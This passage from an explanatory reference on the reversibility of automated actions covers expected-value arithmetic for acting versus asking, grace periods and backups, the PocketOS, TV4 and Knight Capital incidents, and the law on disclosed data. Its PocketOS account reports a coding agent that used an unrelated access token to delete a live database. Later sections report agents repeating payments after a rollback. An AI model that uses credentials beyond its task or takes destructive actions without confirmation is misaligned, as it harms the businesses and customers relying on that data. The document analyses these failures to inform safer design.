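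Both numbers are measured in time, so they leave out costs such as fees, the staff's evening of retyping and the customers who don't come back. They are also only targets, and a firm that has never tried to restore its backup doesn't know how long that takes or whether it works.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, when it disappeared from a server and the backup failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported on 15 October 2026 that the raw footage survived, so the series could be saved, though expensively, by editing all of it again.

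The claim in that headline that an AI agent was responsible came from unnamed sources in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. TV4 first spoke only of a "technical breakdown", then investigated and blamed "the human factor". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. Still, an agent with permission to delete those files could have done the same damage, and recovery would have cost just as much.

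According to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), the series was due to start on 22 November. TV4 moved it to 2027. Tom's Hardware put the lost work at months of editing, while *Aftonbladet*'s sources in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) put it at many hundreds of days, presumably the total for the whole team.

The broadcaster's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that "the raw material is there, so it's no problem", though it would take time. She is right if the only question is whether viewers will get to see the series. The new edit won't match the old one cut for cut, but it counts as an accepted equivalent because TV4 needs a good series, not that particular edit. The editors who have to redo hundreds of days' work might disagree that it's no problem. The extra work was also far from acceptable by this section's standard, since someone could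 have checked the backup before the deletion in a tiny fraction of that time.

### When is a cost acceptable?

Economists have given "acceptable" a fairly exact meaning. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. A developer can wait and still build next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building if it later proves valuable. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping this choice open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

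Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business investment in 1994. As Li explains in *Metis AI* (2026), they compared making an irreversible commitment with exercising a financial option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Someone who exercises the option gets the asset but gives up the chance to wait and learn more. The expected gain therefore has to cover both the price and the value of waiting.

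For example, suppose the travel assistant notices that a customer could take an earlier flight and considers making the change without asking. The change has a 0.7 probability of pleasing the customer, which is worth 10. Otherwise it ruins the customer's plans, which costs 20. Asking first costs 1, for the delay and interruption, and reveals for certain what the customer wants. If the assistant acts and is wrong, someone may be able to put everything right at a cost of *c*.

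| What the assistant does | If the customer wants the change | If the customer doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with no way back | 10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Asks first | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6 |
| Acts, and someone reverses it if it was wrong | 10 | −*c* | 7 − 0.3*c* |

If the change can't be reversed, acting still has a positive expected value, so an assistant choosing only between acting and doing nothing would act. But asking is worth 6, which is much better. If someone can reverse the change, acting is better than asking when 7 − 0.3*c* is greater than 6, or when *c* is below about 3.3.

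A reversal that costs 10 is well above this limit, but once the mistake has happened, the firm should still pay for the reversal because 10 is less than 20. So a firm's willingness to pay to undo its agent's mistakes does not show that the agent was right to act without asking. Lemkin and TV4 were both right to recover what they could, whether or not anyone should have risked the data.

In general, acting beats waiting if *c* < *d*/(1 − *p*), where *d* is the cost of waiting and *p* is the probability that the action is right. The size of the gain doesn't affect this comparison because the assistant gets it either way. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 10. If instead the customer were sitting next to the screen and *d* were only 0.1, the limit would fall from 3.3 to about 0.3.

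Whether the cost of reversing an action is acceptable depends on the situation as well as the action. The same cancellation fee may be acceptable for a reliable agent working at night and unacceptable for an unreliable one whose user is available. Canonaco and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the cost of reversal, which is simple to enforce but will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others.

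A reliable enough assistant may act even when it can't undo the action. If it is right 97% of the time, the expected loss from an irreversible mistake is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. This holds only because the loss in the example is limited to 20, and the assistant should ask if a mistake would mean a loss of 2,000.

Li draws a stronger conclusion, that programs which maximise expected value are biased towards irreversible action because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation. The example suggests that maximising expected value isn't the cause. All three values in the table are ordinary expected values, and the value for asking is the highest by a wide margin. The bias appears when someone leaves "ask first" out of the list of options, or doesn't let the later choice depend on the answer.

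*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can reach its goal through either of two doors, each in 10 steps, but one of them is locked. If the agent guesses wrong, it needs 8 more steps to walk to the other door, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. A switch 2 steps out of the way shows which door is locked, so checking it first takes 12 steps. By the rule above, guessing would be better only if a wrong guess added fewer than 2/0.5 = 4 steps.

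Many planning programs never check the switch because they search for one fixed sequence of movements. A fixed sequence can't go left or right depending on what the agent sees, so visiting the switch would waste 2 steps. The paper's planner lets a plan branch after an observation. It minimises an ordinary expected cost, which it estimates as the average time to the goal over several possible futures, counting an irreversible failure as all of the remaining time. Across nine simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes, it had the highest average success rate of the planners compared.

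### Hidden mistakes and unreliable backups

The calculation assumes above all that someone will notice the mistake. If nobody notices that the customer didn't want the earlier flight, nobody reverses the change, and the full loss of 20 remains. Even if reversing a mistake causes no further loss, acting is worth 7 − 6*u* when a fraction *u* of mistakes goes unnoticed. In this example, the agent should therefore ask first if people would overlook more than one mistake in six.

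Customers tend to notice a wrong flight, but other mistakes are much harder to notice. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website about connecting business software, gives the example of a program that successfully prepares an offer letter with the wrong price in it. No step has failed, so nothing triggers a compensating step. A saga protects against failures that the software can detect, so it misses many of an agent's mistakes, which look like successes.

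The calculation also treats *c* as known in advance. TV4 presumably expected to recover a deleted series by copying some files from a backup, but recovery required editing the whole series again. Suppose reversal costs the travel firm 1 if its backup works, but the full loss of 20 stands if the backup fails. The average cost of a mistake stays below 3.3 only if the backup fails less than about 12% of the time.

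The person the assistant asks may not know the answer either. If a busy manager would catch only four out of five mistakes, asking is worth 4.8 instead of 6, and the acceptable cost of reversal rises to about 7.3. This is an argument for letting agents take actions that people can easily undo. Approval is less valuable if reviewers hardly look, and a bad result may be easier to recognise than a bad proposal.

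The value of *c* also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose reversing a mistake costs 10 in total, of which the firm pays 3 and the customer 7. If the firm receives the gains and counts only its own share of the cost, acting is worth 7 − 0.9 = 6.1, slightly more than asking. If the customer's share is included, acting is worth only 4. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures only the firm's profit. An owner who wanted the assistant to consider everyone affected would have to include costs that don't appear in the firm's books.

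Finally, the value 7 − 0.3*c* is correct only if a mistake does no harm before someone reverses it. That may be true of a flight three months away that the firm changes back the same afternoon, but not of the bookings database, because customers keep phoning the firm while staff restore the data.

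## Reversed before harm occurs

Even a cheap and perfect recovery of the bookings database doesn't restore the business the travel firm loses in the meantime. Whether someone reverses an action before it does harm depends on how long the reversal takes and how soon the harm begins.

### Adding up the loss

The loss from a mistaken action has three parts:

total loss = harm accumulated during the reversal delay + cost of reversal + residual loss

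The reversal delay is the time from the action to its completed reversal. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. Each loss belongs in only one part of the sum. For example, sales missed during an outage count as harm during the delay, not as residual loss.

Suppose an action causes no harm for the first *g* hours, after which harm grows by *h* per hour. Reversing the action after *D* hours limits the harm to *h* × (*D* − *g*), or to zero if *D* is shorter than *g*.

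Suppose the travel firm sells trips online day and night and loses €200 for every hour without its booking system. In one case, the assistant deletes the database, so harm starts immediately. Restoring it costs €150 in staff time, and bookings worth €50 are never recovered. In the other case, the assistant cancels the firm's subscription to its booking software, which keeps working for the 48 hours the firm has already paid for. Renewing the subscription costs €20 in staff time.

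| Reversal delay | Database deleted, harm starts at once | Subscription cancelled, harm starts after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 × €200 + €150 + €50 = €600 | €0 + €20 = €20 |
| 4 hours | 4 × €200 + €150 + €50 = €1,000 | €0 + €20 = €20 |
| 50 hours | 50 × €200 + €150 + €50 = €10,200 | 2 × €200 + €20 = €420 |

After the database is deleted, each hour by which the firm speeds up the reversal saves it €200, but no reversal is fast enough to prevent all the harm. After the subscription is cancelled, the firm only needs to reverse the cancellation within 48 hours, and doing so sooner has no added benefit. The firm should therefore shorten the average delay in restoring the database, but for the subscription it should reduce the chance of taking longer than 48 hours.

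Often nobody knows when the harm will begin. If a cancelled airline seat goes straight back on sale, the customer can have it back until somebody else buys it. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to appear at any moment and appears after ten hours on average. The probability that the seat is still free after *D* hours is then e^(−*D*/10), which is about 90% after one hour, 67% after four and 37% after ten. Each hour of delay lowers the chance that the firm can reverse the cancellation before any harm occurs, but it may still be able to.

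### PocketOS: a full recovery that came too late

The deletion of PocketOS's database on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026 shows that these parts do not always go together. The company's founder, Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

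Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, hosted the volume. To delete it, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway's API did not require confirmation.

Railway kept a customer's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

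Crane noticed almost at once and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, staff at rental counters had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that discrepancy alone to take weeks to fix.

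The data was later recovered, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane announced the recovery in a message dated Monday 27 April. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* says the recovery came two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up any backups.

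Detecting the problem took at most ten minutes of the roughly two-day reversal delay, well under 1%, so better monitoring would have helped very little. Nearly all the delay came from finding out whether recovery was possible and carrying it out.

Tech.co and the OECD both describe a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion. By then the rental firms were working again with the three-month-old copy, but the large gaps in their data had not yet been filled. So 30 hours is neither exactly how long the software was down nor how long the full recovery took.

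The deletion was reversible in principle, but it was not reversed before it caused harm. If the recovery was complete, no data was permanently lost, but the deletion had already disrupted the rental firms' Saturday, and people had spent the day retyping bookings. The recovery may even have created more work, since the firms had presumably been entering new records into the old copy, and someone then had to merge these with the recovered ones.

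Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. If a program sent the same instruction through Railway's API, the volume was deleted immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the incident, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

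If Railway already had off-site copies of everything, "permanent" probably meant only that Railway didn't normally use them to undo customers' mistakes. In that case, part of PocketOS's delay may have been the time Railway took to decide to make an exception, and Crane's public complaint may have shortened it.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions by programs. If that rule had been in force in April, Crane could presumably have restored the volume on Friday afternoon, soon after noticing the deletion, and the Saturday customers would have found their bookings.

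### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Automated trading produced similar problems long before AI agents. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened, based on an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

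In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched the old code on. When marked orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old code.

The old code split each customer's order into many small ones, and it should have stopped once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the old code, so it didn't stop. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

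Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty component and the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected them from several sources.

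Knight then tried to reverse the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because the newest change seemed the most likely cause. Those servers then also ran the old code, so more orders set off the same fault. The rollback restored the earlier version of the software, but incoming orders still carried the marker, and that version was safe only when they didn't.

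Knight could have disconnected the system from the market without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect, and they looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. Stopping an action is a separate step from reversing it, and it makes sense to stop first when each further step by the agent adds to the harm. Popper (2012), writing in the *New York Times*, put the loss at about $10 million a minute. Assuming, as an approximation, that the loss grew evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. At PocketOS, stopping the agent after the ninth second would have achieved nothing, because the harm came from the missing data.

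Knight's case also shows that the cost of reversal can grow during the delay. The firm could not hand back most of the shares, so it had to make opposite trades at market prices, and the cost depended on how many shares it had accumulated. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors bought or sold at worse prices than they would otherwise have got. Others got better prices, and Knight's later trades did not reverse those gains.

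### Cancelling trades after the fact

Rules set by regulators and exchanges prevented Knight from handing the shares back. Two years earlier, the exchanges had cancelled trades on a large scale after US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes on 6 May 2010. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that one stock worth more than $40 had traded at a penny.

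After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last price before that period. If a stock stood at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it in the panic for $15 got the shares back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not, even though that price was almost as low. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but let many more stand at badly depressed prices.

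These trades had no undo command, but the exchanges later agreed on a way to reverse them. They could do this because they had authority over both sides of every trade.

Cancelling a trade to undo one person's loss can cause a loss for someone else. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares of that stock at $15 and sold them at $39 a few minutes later. The cancellation removes the purchase but not the sale, so the trader has sold 1,000 shares without having any. If the trader then has to buy them at $40, a profit of $24,000 becomes a loss of $1,000. Schapiro acknowledged that cancellations could hurt people who had stepped in to buy while everyone else was selling. FOW reports that during the crash, firms whose programs had automatically shut down considered the possibility of cancelled trades when deciding what to do next. The prospect of cancellation, which protects sellers, can therefore discourage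 the buyers who would have stopped the fall.

Schapiro also objected that the exchanges set the threshold case by case, so nobody could know in advance which trades would stand. Clear rules were in place by the time of Knight's failure. Schapiro said they gave the market certainty about which of Knight's trades the exchanges could cancel, in a statement quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of some 148 affected stocks. Knight wanted to cancel more, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the campaign group Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012).

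The SEC's position was reasonable, and I think most people who had traded with Knight would agree, since otherwise they would have paid for its mistake. The trades of 2010 and 2012 were physically just as easy to cancel, but they differed in who would pay and whether the rules allowed it.

### Moving the harm later

People can try to reverse actions faster, and they can also design actions so that the harm starts later. The common methods of delaying harm differ in what they postpone.

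| Method | What changes at once | What waits until the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled deletion | Nothing, and people can go on using the data | The data's disappearance |
| Soft deletion | The data disappear from normal use | The data's destruction |
| Send delay | The message leaves the sender's screen | Its delivery |
| Settlement period | Buyer and seller are bound to a price | Delivery of the shares and the money |

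Only scheduled deletion postpones all the harm from a missing database. Soft deletion keeps the data recoverable, but people who need the data must do without them until someone restores them. Railway's 48-hour rule appears to be a form of soft deletion. In May 2026 a customer reported deleting the wrong volume and said it had gone from the live system (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*). According to Railway's automatic reply, a link in an email would restore it within 48 hours. So the rule would have made an outage at PocketOS much shorter, but would not have prevented it.

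A send delay holds a message briefly so the sender can stop it before anyone reads it. A settlement period gives an exchange time to cancel a trade before shares change hands, but the parties are still bound by the trade. Knight was bound by its trades as soon as it made them and had no right to cancel, so it could not use the days before delivery to undo them.

A grace period covers only the actions its designers had in mind. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, and was told these were "two very different scenarios". Railway has safeguards for the deletion of a whole volume, but a command inside the database leaves the volume in place, so the grace period never starts. An agent with access to the database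 can delete data either way.

Delays are also a problem when a person needs an action to take effect immediately. Someone who has found a leaked password or a stranger's medical records in a shared folder doesn't want them to stay there for two more days. Systems therefore tend to have a way to skip the delay, and an agent that can use it has no grace period. In a separate post on how Railway built its delayed deletion, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes immediately if the delay setting is off or if details such as the user's identity are missing. It would be safer to keep the data when details are missing and to let only a person skip the delay.

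The provider can also make the mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, which recovered because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A 48-hour restoration link is of little use if the service behind it is down for part of that time.

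### Does anyone look in time?

A grace period does nothing unless someone notices the mistake before it ends. This matters a good deal for agents, because people often use them so that they don't have to watch the work themselves.

Whether a 48-hour grace period is long enough also depends on when it starts. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a founder who was still at work saw it within minutes. At an office that closes for the weekend, the grace period would have expired on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned. A grace period counted in working days would suit such a firm better.

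It also matters whether the mistake has visible effects. After a soft deletion, the software that needs the data usually stops working, and somebody complains. A scheduled deletion causes no trouble until the deadline, so it can delay discovery as well as harm. In the subscription example, the booking software works normally for 48 hours after the cancellation, and if nobody reads the confirmation email, the staff find out when it stops. Some system administrators combine both methods by switching a system off for a while before they delete it and waiting to see who complains. They accept some disruption to prevent greater harm later.

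Ordinary backups have similar deadlines. In early 2026, according to Railway's *Backups*, the service kept daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If an agent writes a wrong price into a database and no one notices for three months, every remaining copy will contain the error.

Notices don't help if nobody reads them, as happened with the 97 emails at Knight. A firm that runs many agents may receive so many notices of pending deletions that its staff stop opening them. A notice is more useful if it goes to a named person who needs the data, and if the system keeps the data when that person doesn't reply, because keeping data is easier to reverse than deleting it.

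When losses grow by millions of dollars a minute, no person can react quickly enough, so software has to stop the action. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but its systems didn't enforce it. Its monitoring software didn't raise an alarm or even display the limit, so the person watching the screen had to remember it. An automatic stop at that figure would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The exchanges had adopted a similar safeguard for individual stocks after proposing, in 2010, a five-minute pause in trading whenever a price moved by more than 10% in five minutes. Such pauses halted trading in some of the stocks that Knight's orders disrupted.

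An automatic stop gives people time to decide, but someone still has to make the decision. Undoing an action also doesn't prevent the agent from repeating it, because correcting the model's behaviour through training takes a separate period of time, called the retraining latency.

### Harm to people in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". This rule applies when the European Commission considers adding to the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI, which carry extra duties. The Commission may add a use if it is about as dangerous as those already listed, and *Article 7* gives eleven criteria for judging the danger. The rule is part of the criterion in paragraph 2(i), which is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical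 means available.

Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a person's welfare payments. If an official spots the error before the next payment is due, the money arrives as usual and there may be no adverse impact. If the official spots it two months later, the office can easily pay everything it owes, but by then the person may have gone without food or lost their home. On a natural reading, the rule prevents the Commission from treating the second outcome as easily reversible, however simple the correction was, so for these interests a reversal counts for little unless it comes before the harm.

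The rule treats a minor effect on someone's rights the same as a grave one, but the Commission can still distinguish between them because a separate criterion covers how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The criteria apply to kinds of use, such as deciding who receives welfare, and not to single tool calls. They don't prohibit anything by themselves. The Commission must also consider them before removing a use from the list, so a provider could not get an exemption merely by showing that its system has an undo function.

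When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it left Article 7 unchanged but postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027.

EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The travel firm's customers lose some of that protection as soon as a stranger reads the customer list, even if the firm notices the mistake within a minute.

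## Information that has been disclosed

Information is disclosed when it reaches someone who did not have it and whose memory and copies the discloser does not control. When a stranger opens a travel firm's customer list that was sent to them by mistake, the firm still has its own copy but has lost control over who knows the contents.

One surviving copy is enough to undo a deletion, as it was for PocketOS. Undoing a disclosure requires removing every copy, so a forgotten copy that could restore a deleted database would also keep disclosed information available. If a firm has three independent backups that each work 90% of the time, at least one will work 99.9% of the time. But if an agent mistakenly sends a list to ten people, and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting it, the chance that all ten delete it is only about 60%. With fifty recipients, the chance is about 8%.

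A sender can't check whether a recipient has deleted every copy. *Agency averts harm by recalling email*, from the New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner, describes a misdirected email that the recipient had already opened. A staff member visited the recipient, who showed how they had deleted the message and assured the staff member that they had not copied or forwarded it. The regulator called this a good catch, and few senders will do better. But it worked because the company knew the recipient and had reason to trust them. An empty inbox doesn't rule out a photo of the screen or a copy on another device, and the recipient had presumably already read the email.

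Each recipient can also pass the information on, and once someone does, the original sender may not know whom to ask to delete it. For this reason, *Common data protection mistakes and how to fix them*, from the British data protection regulator (ICO), recommends trying to recall a misdirected email as soon as possible and, if that fails, asking the recipient to delete it. A recall prevents the disclosure if it succeeds before anyone opens the message, but after that, deletion can only limit the consequences.

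In the classification by Waghmare and Sufi, saving a copy first can improve the rating of some actions but never that of a disclosure.

### What can still be changed

After information has been disclosed, it may still become less valuable to whoever has it, the law may limit what they can do with it, and someone may be able to stop it from spreading further.

A leaked password is useless once its owner has changed it, but a leaked diagnosis remains true. Many secrets fall somewhere between the two. A bank can replace a card number in a few days, and the dates of a holiday stop being sensitive when the traveller gets home. Replacing a secret does not undo any earlier use of it. If someone used the password before the owner changed it, whatever they read has also been disclosed, and it may include information that nobody can replace.

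A later rollback can undo the replacement of a leaked password or key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which a single-use key reappeared after someone restored the system from a saved copy. Similarly, if the travel firm replaces a leaked password and then restores its accounts from the previous night's backup, the leaked password may start working again.

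The law can limit the use of information that people can't forget. In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other relevant documents, sometimes millions of them, and occasionally includes confidential exchanges with its lawyer by mistake. These exchanges are normally privileged, meaning that the other side has no right to them. Courts used to disagree about whether disclosing them by mistake ended the privilege. A few held that it always did, and a few that only an intentional disclosure could. Most considered how careless the party had been and how soon it had asked for the documents back.

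Rule 502(b) in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article V. Privileges* (2023), which Congress added in 2008, takes the middle position. After a disclosure in a federal case or to a federal agency, the privilege survives if three conditions hold:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder of the privilege had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

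In a lawsuit, the holder can then claim the document back. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires a recipient notified of the claim to promptly return, lock away or destroy the document and any copies. The opposing lawyers may still remember what it said, but a ban on using it prevents most of the harm if the main danger was that they would use it in court.

This remedy can fail if nobody checked the documents properly before they were disclosed. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes a case in which the investment firm Arena voluntarily gave federal prosecutors more than 22,000 documents, of which over 5,400 were privileged. Arena realised this about a year later and sent a letter demanding them back within 24 hours. In August 2026 the judge ruled that Arena had lost the privilege in all of them. Its lawyers had told a contractor to mark certain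 documents as not privileged if they contained any of seven terms, including the name of an Arena lawyer. Nobody had checked a reasonably large sample by hand, though there was no deadline. A firm that let an agent select documents and checked none of its choices would probably have the same difficulty.

The parties can also agree on protection in advance, but a private agreement binds only the people who made it. A federal court may order that disclosures connected with a case will not end the privilege, and that order also applies in other federal and state cases.

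Courts can sometimes stop disclosed information from spreading further. In *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009), a company had probably misused a competitor's secret drawings for subway brakes, and a lower court had barred it from showing the drawings to others and from taking on new contracts for the brakes. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside and held that misusing a secret does not always cause irreparable harm. Some judges had concluded otherwise after the court's earlier remark that a trade secret "once lost, is lost forever". A judge may presume irreparable harm and forbid disclosure if a company is likely to spread the secret. If the company only wants to use the secret itself, money can often make up for the owner's lost sales, and the company has its own reasons to keep the secret from competitors.

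A court order can still be useful after some of the information has been disclosed. In *Hercules Pharms., Inc. v. Cherne* (2025), a manager had moved to a competing drug distributor and had already told it some of his former employer's confidential prices. The Second Circuit upheld an order against him. Its evidence of irreparable harm included that disclosure, his approaches to the former employer's customers, and a clause in his contract saying that a breach would cause irreparable injury.

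### The mis-sent customer list

How much of this helps the travel firm depends first on what was in the list.

| What the stranger has learned | What could make it useless | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords for the firm's booking site | New passwords, within minutes | Anything that someone did or read with the old ones |
| Passport numbers | New passports, for a fee and after a wait | Names and dates of birth |
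| When customers will be away from home | The end of each trip | The risk of burglary until then |
| Email addresses | New addresses, which few customers would want | Convincing fake messages about real bookings |
| That one traveller needs dialysis | Nothing | All of it |

The law on permitted use gives the firm limited protection. Rule 502(b) protects only privileged documents and lawyers' preparatory work. A customer list may count as a trade secret, which New York courts define broadly enough to include a compilation of information that gives a business an advantage. But to win, the owner has to show that someone used the secret in breach of an agreement or duty, or discovered it by improper means. The Second Circuit quotes the Supreme Court's statement that trade secret law does not protect against discovery through accidental disclosure. On that view, the firm would have a stronger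 case against an employee who took the list to a competitor than against a stranger who received it by mistake.

Whether the list spreads further depends mostly on who received it. A hotel that works with the firm will probably delete the list and confirm that it has, because it wants to keep the firm's business, but a criminal will sell it. If the assistant had put the list on a public web page, the firm wouldn't know who had it.

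In Britain, the firm must also record the breach and, if someone's rights are likely to be at risk, report it to the regulator, if possible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. According to ICO's *What is an accidental personal information breach?*, it must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Customers can then change a password or ask a neighbour to watch the house, though telling them does not take the information back from the stranger.

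Disclosures also vary in how reversible they are, even though the first table in this reference has "No" in every column for the customer list. If the assistant sent only passwords to a partner hotel, and the firm replaced them before anyone tried them, the residual loss would be close to zero. If the assistant published the medical notes, hardly anything could reduce the loss. The firm can limit the loss most easily before the mistake, for example by giving the assistant a list without the medical notes.

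### The output commit problem

Returning a computer system to an earlier state does not undo what it has already sent. Engineers first studied this problem in systems of many programs that exchange messages. Such a system saves its state from time to time as a checkpoint. After a crash, it restarts from a checkpoint and repeats the lost work.

That is safe as long as the work stays inside the system. But the outside world "cannot be relied on to roll back", according to Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002). A printer, for example, can't take back a character it has printed. If a system prints a receipt, crashes and restarts from before the sale, the customer holds a receipt for a sale the system has no record of.

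The output commit problem is that a system must hold each outgoing message until it can recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails later. One solution is to save a new checkpoint just before sending. Another is to log every unpredictable event, such as each incoming message, so that the system can replay the log to reach exactly the same state. Elnozahy and colleagues measure how much this protection delays each message and slows the system.

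If the travel assistant's software ignores the problem, the double payment described earlier can come about like this, along with a second email:

1. At 10:00 the software saves a checkpoint. The assistant's context says that it should pay a hotel a €300 deposit and email the hotel a traveller's itinerary.
2. At 10:01 the assistant pays the deposit and sends the email.
3. At 10:02 the program crashes before it has saved anything new.
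4. At 10:03 the software restores the checkpoint from 10:00. The hotel has the money and the itinerary, but the context lists both tasks as still to do.
5. At 10:04 the assistant pays another €300 and sends the email again.

To prevent this, the software could save a note before step 2, such as "about to pay €300, reference 7731", which would survive the crash. The note wouldn't show whether the payment had gone through, but the assistant could ask the bank about reference 7731. The assistant could also repeat the request with the same reference, since many payment services recognise a repeated reference and don't pay twice.

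This works only if the second request carries the same reference. An ordinary program can reuse a saved reference, but a language model that writes its own requests may make up a new one. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, using Claude Code's restore function with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a transfer, the software returned it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent made the transfer again with a new reference, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

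A search of user and developer reports for 12 well-known agent frameworks also found related problems in every one, including duplicate emails and repeated card charges. The number of reports doesn't show how often these problems occur, and some reports involve retries or repeated calls without any restoration. But none of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call will take effect exactly once.

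*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call was essentially the same, the agent would receive the old result and the call would not be sent again. If the recipient or the amount differed, the software would block the call until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the work. The researchers had not built this system when they published the design, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call. It seems safer to let ordinary software create and save the reference, at least for payments.

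After an agent is restored to an earlier state, it may repeat a payment or an email. Repeating the payment costs another €300, which the hotel may refund, while resending the same itinerary gives the hotel no new information. The greater danger with email is that the agent loses its record of having sent it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this an orphaned effect. In the paper's example, an agent creates an access key for a cloud service, and a crash returns it to a point before it asked for the key. The agent then creates a second key and manages only that one, while the first stays active and untracked.

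Suppose the assistant had sent the customer list to the wrong address at 10:01. From 10:03 its context would contain no trace of the email. Unless someone checked the mail server's log, the firm would not know that it had customers to warn. If a second attempt went to the right address, the job would look as if it had gone well. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a bad record can trace which effects need compensation. Those links would have to be stored where a rollback can't erase them.

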